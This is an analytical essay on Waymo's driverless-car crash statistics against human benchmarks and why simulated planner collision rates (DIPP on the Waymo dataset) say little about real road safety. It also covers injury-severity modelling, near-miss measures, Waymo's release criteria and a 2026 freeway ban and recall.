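Waymo's driverless cars have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. Their injury crashes are more than a million times rarer per mile than DIPP's collisions in simulation, but very little of that gap reflects how well the planner drives.

### Waymo's crashes by outcome

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller shares in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes how many of its cars were in crashes per million miles, next to an estimate for human drivers on similar streets:

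| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car (or, for humans, the driver's own car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury row covers about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The last row covers only three, against about 58. With so few crashes, chance could have affected the count, and the true reduction might be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when the police report confirms it, and marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so even one or two unknowns could matter. Waymo does not compare deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a significant result.

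The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark for human drivers predicts 404, and 7 with pedestrians, where it predicts 93. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but a sixth of those predicted for human drivers.

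### The human benchmark

American regulators require operators of driverless cars to report crashes under a Standing General Order. Waymo counts its own crashes from those public reports. For human drivers, it uses police records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100. A Waymo car that hits a human-driven car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

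Waymo also weights the human crash rate towards the areas where its cars drive most. This matters because crash rates vary between places. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

The last choice is to correct for injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which the US road safety agency estimates at 32% of all injury crashes. If Waymo does this by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82% after the correction. Waymo makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

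Waymo's researchers have published the method in two papers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first covered 7.1 million miles and reported a rate of injury crashes 85% lower than the human benchmark, and the second covered 56.7 million miles.

### Outside checks and objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, judged which of the reported crashes an ordinary driver would have told the police about. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 22% of 736 crashes from several companies met this standard. Of the crashes that did, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. Electrek gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, a reduction of 68%. Allowing for chance variation with 64 crashes, the reduction could be anywhere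 from about 60% to 76%.

IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The agreement is reassuring because IIHS sorted the reports itself, although both comparisons depend on Waymo's mileage figures. The sorting involves judgement. For example, if someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers assumed that nobody would have called the police. An error in the other direction is probably larger, because the human count includes only crashes reported to the police, and about half of crashes are never reported.

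The results for single cities are less consistent. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures use different outcomes, years and benchmarks, and it isn't clear how much each difference contributes to the gap. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than for human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this is based on about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate, a car would have two crashes in that distance.

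*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT and objects that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so old miles may be a poor guide to the current version. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting them by release would leave too few crashes to analyse. Waymo is right about the recent miles. Quartz (2026) put the total at just over 220 million miles in March, so close to a fifth of all the miles came in the next three months. But Reimer's point holds for any single release. If a new version doubled the injury crash rate over 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes to 183, and the published average would hardly change.

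Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo answers that the comparison measures the effect of replacing existing traffic with its cars. It also cites a study of insurance claims, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, that covers 25 million miles. Injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars, and 90% lower than for those from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but the study has no benchmark made up only of sober, attentive drivers.

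Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which means one fewer person who could be hurt in a crash. Waymo replies that the airbag figures do not depend on passengers and fell by about as much as the injury figures. This seems a sufficient answer, at least for crashes between vehicles.

The benchmark adjusts for place but not for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Human drivers crash more late at night, so the omission could favour either Waymo or the human drivers, depending on when Waymo's cars drive. Electrek reports that a higher share of Waymo's crashes than of human crashes happened in the dark, but this is hard to interpret without the share of miles driven in the dark.

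### One collision per mile

In closed-loop tests, DIPP had five collisions in 100 replayed scenes that averaged 77.6 m, a total of 4.8 miles, or about one collision per mile. Waymo's cars have an injury crash every 1.5 million miles. DIPP's collision rate is not a usable forecast of injury crashes on the road. It would imply that DIPP is more than a million times as dangerous as Waymo's cars, which is absurd for a planner that drove close to the recorded path in most scenes.

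The recorded drives contain false contacts in 0.61% of scenes. At 60 m per scene, these would count as more than 160,000 collisions per million miles.

To forecast injuries from a simulated collision rate, a researcher would need to add up the contributions of every kind of encounter $k$:

$$\text{injury crashes per mile}=\sum_k E_k\,p_k\,(1-f_k)\,q_k$$

Here $E_k$ is the number of such encounters per mile of ordinary driving, and $p_k$ is the share in which the simulated planner touches something. Of those contacts, a share $f_k$ would not happen on a road, because the other driver would brake or because a bounding box was in the wrong place. The last factor, $q_k$, is the share of real contacts that injure somebody. Tests on the dataset estimate only $p_k$, and only for scenes that Waymo selected for difficulty.

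Guessing the missing numbers doesn't produce a useful crash rate. Suppose 1% of ordinary driving is as hard as DIPP's scenes, 99% of its contacts in those scenes would not happen on a real road, and one real contact in ten injures someone. DIPP would then have ten injury crashes per million miles, if it never hit anything in easy traffic. If each of the three guesses could be wrong by a factor of three, the rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 270, a range that includes the rates of both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

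A larger test set drawn from the same dataset would still contain too little driving to estimate a planner's real crash rate. A planner that drove all of the roughly 46,500 standard validation windows without a collision would have covered about 1,700 miles. By the rule of three for zero observed events, its true collision rate could still be as high as three in that distance, or about 1,700 per million miles. The full dataset has 574 hours of driving, which is 11,500 miles at 20 mph. A typical human driver would have about a 4% chance of an injury crash over that distance.

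### Severity and fault

The collision rate in these tests gives every contact the same weight. On real roads, most reported contacts are minor. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, leaving out those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Crash researchers call this change delta-V and use it to estimate the risk of injury. If two vehicles with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ meet at a closing speed $v_{\text{rel}}$ and do not bounce apart, the first one's delta-V is

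$$\Delta v_1=\frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,v_{\text{rel}}$$

If a 2,200 kg ego vehicle hits a stationary 1,400 kg car at 5 m/s, its own speed changes by 1.9 m/s and the other car's by 3.1 m/s. If it hits a 75 kg pedestrian at the same speed, the pedestrian's speed changes by 4.8 m/s, with no seat belt or car body for protection.

Researchers then fit a curve to past crashes that gives the probability of injury at each delta-V. A common form is

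$$P(\text{injury})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta\,\Delta v)}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the type of crash and the person. Adding up these probabilities over a test gives an expected number of injuries. Imagine that the risk is 0.1% at a delta-V of 0.4 m/s and 20% at 8 m/s. A planner with ten contacts at the lower value would be expected to injure 0.01 people, and one with two contacts at the higher value 0.4. The second planner has a fifth of the collisions but 40 times the expected injuries.

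Planning researchers could do this on the Waymo scenes, because a simulator has each vehicle's speed at contact and its size, which they could use to estimate its mass. In log replay the result would often be too high, because replayed drivers do not brake before the impact.

The road statistics also include crashes regardless of fault. Waymo counts every crash with the outcome being counted, whoever caused it, and treats fault as a legal question. According to Electrek, Waymo was mostly not at fault in the crashes that IIHS studied. The insurance study comes closer to measuring fault, because people usually claim against the party they hold responsible.

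### Near misses

A planner that often avoids a crash by only half a second has a collision rate of zero until its first crash. Traffic researchers use two main measures to find these near misses.

Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car doing 15 m/s that is 30 m behind one doing 5 m/s has a time to collision of three seconds. The score that NAVSIM uses includes a check of this kind. The measure misses the danger of tailgating. If two cars are 5 m apart and both drive at 20 m/s, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite. But if the car in front brakes at 6 m/s² and the one behind takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, they collide at a closing speed of 6 m/s. The measure also misses a car that passes close beside a cyclist without ever being on course to hit them.

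Post-encroachment time suits crossing paths. It is the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths cross and the other arriving there. If the ego vehicle, turning left, clears that area four seconds into the scene and the oncoming car reaches it at five seconds, the post-encroachment time is one second.

This measure can make a bad decision look safe, because an oncoming driver who brakes hard arrives later. A reckless turn among car-following agents can therefore end with a comfortable margin. Time to collision, measured throughout the encounter, would capture the danger just before the driver braked.

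Both measures can be computed from the positions, speeds and bounding boxes in the dataset, though tracking errors of a few tenths of a metre matter when the gap is small. Neither gives a crash rate by itself, because that requires counts of both near misses and crashes on the same roads, which the dataset cannot provide.

### Reconstructed fatal crashes and Waymo's release criteria

Fatal crashes are rare, so Waymo's researchers have also reconstructed past ones between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. They simulated each crash with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

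Drivers who cause fatal crashes are often speeding, drunk or distracted, so a car that never does those things would avoid most of the crashes in the first result without any skill. The 82% is therefore better evidence of how the software responds to danger. Neither figure covers crashes that only software would cause, because the sample contains only human mistakes.

Waymo uses several such methods together to decide whether a new software version is ready. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve acceptance criteria. Six of them concern mainly how the car behaves in traffic, and these are the easiest to compare with the dataset's scores:

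| Waymo's criterion | What it covers | Nearest score on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of an alert human driver | Collision rate |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity | None |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and strandings, including delays to others | Progress |
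| Rules of the road | Scenario tests and rates of violations | Red-light violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | None of its own |
| High severity | Scenarios that could cause severe injury | None |

The other six cover system hazards, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, software bugs, the tracking of unresolved risks, and monitoring of cars in service.

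Waymo predicts collision risk by combining collisions and near misses from its driving with simulations of how they could have gone differently, and compares the result with human drivers. This method includes some of the factors missing from the forecast above, but it relies on Waymo's own driving data.

No single criterion determines whether a release is approved. A committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also cap the fleet's mileage or introduce the release in stages.

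Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, because they want the industry and regulators to agree on the measures first. Outsiders therefore can't check how demanding the criteria are, or whether a particular release passed by a wide margin.

Waymo also has a "hillclimbing report", a set of quick measurements for checking whether one software version improves on the last. Waymo considers the report in its decision, but it is not one of the twelve criteria. Collision rate, displacement error and jerk on the dataset are most like these measurements, since they are useful for comparing versions but cannot establish that a car is ready for the road.

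### The freeway closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 the next day. The officers were running a traffic break, which slows all the traffic behind them, and one swerved in front of the Waymo car to hold it back.

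On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department's spokesman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every market. It said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

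Waymo had already tried to fix the fault. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges) reports that the company had paused freeway rides in May and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in closed construction zones. After the November ban, Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists two faults, entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

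A planner that made the same mistake on the dataset could get excellent scores, because the data contain no traffic cones, ramp-closure signs or hand signals. It could drive through the closed lanes at a steady speed without leaving the mapped road or its route. Its collision rate would be zero unless it touched a worker or a vehicle, its jerk would be low, and it would make full progress. A planner that stopped at the cones would lose progress.

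Displacement error would depend on what the recorded car did. If that car had also entered the closure, a planner that copied it would have an error of zero. If it had taken the diversion, a planner that entered the closure would have a large error, but no larger than one that chose a different legal route. The traffic break is similar. The dataset does not label police cars, and a planner that overtook them smoothly would score better on progress than one that stayed behind.

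Waymo's crash statistics would not include these events either, because there was no contact and the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when another driver swerves to avoid it and hits a pole, because police records don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. Of Waymo's twelve criteria, the most relevant are compliance with the rules of the road and monitoring of cars in service. Without the targets, nobody outside the company can tell whether the results on either one showed a problem before the freeway service resumed in late July.

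### Ride comfort in service

Much less is public about how Waymo's cars feel to ride in than about how often they crash. Waymo's safety page has no figures for hard braking, jerk, lateral acceleration or passenger ratings, and none of the twelve criteria covers ride comfort. The federal order covers crashes, so its public records leave out a stop that throws a passenger against the seat belt without causing an injury or a collision.

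The crash data provide only indirect evidence about hard braking. Front-to-rear crashes fell least, and one partial explanation could be a car braking harder than the driver behind expects. But Waymo's published table does not separate crashes in which its car was hit from behind from those in which it hit the car ahead, and even alert drivers get hit from behind at red lights.

Outsiders could measure comfort by fixing a phone to the floor of the car to record acceleration directly. Helicopter video is too imprecise, because its errors of about a metre would make any calculation of jerk unreliable. Recording a few hundred of the more than half a million rides Waymo gives each week, along with trips by human drivers on the same streets, would show how often Waymo's cars and human drivers exceed the limits that passengers tolerate. Timing the trips would also show whether the gentler rides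 took longer.
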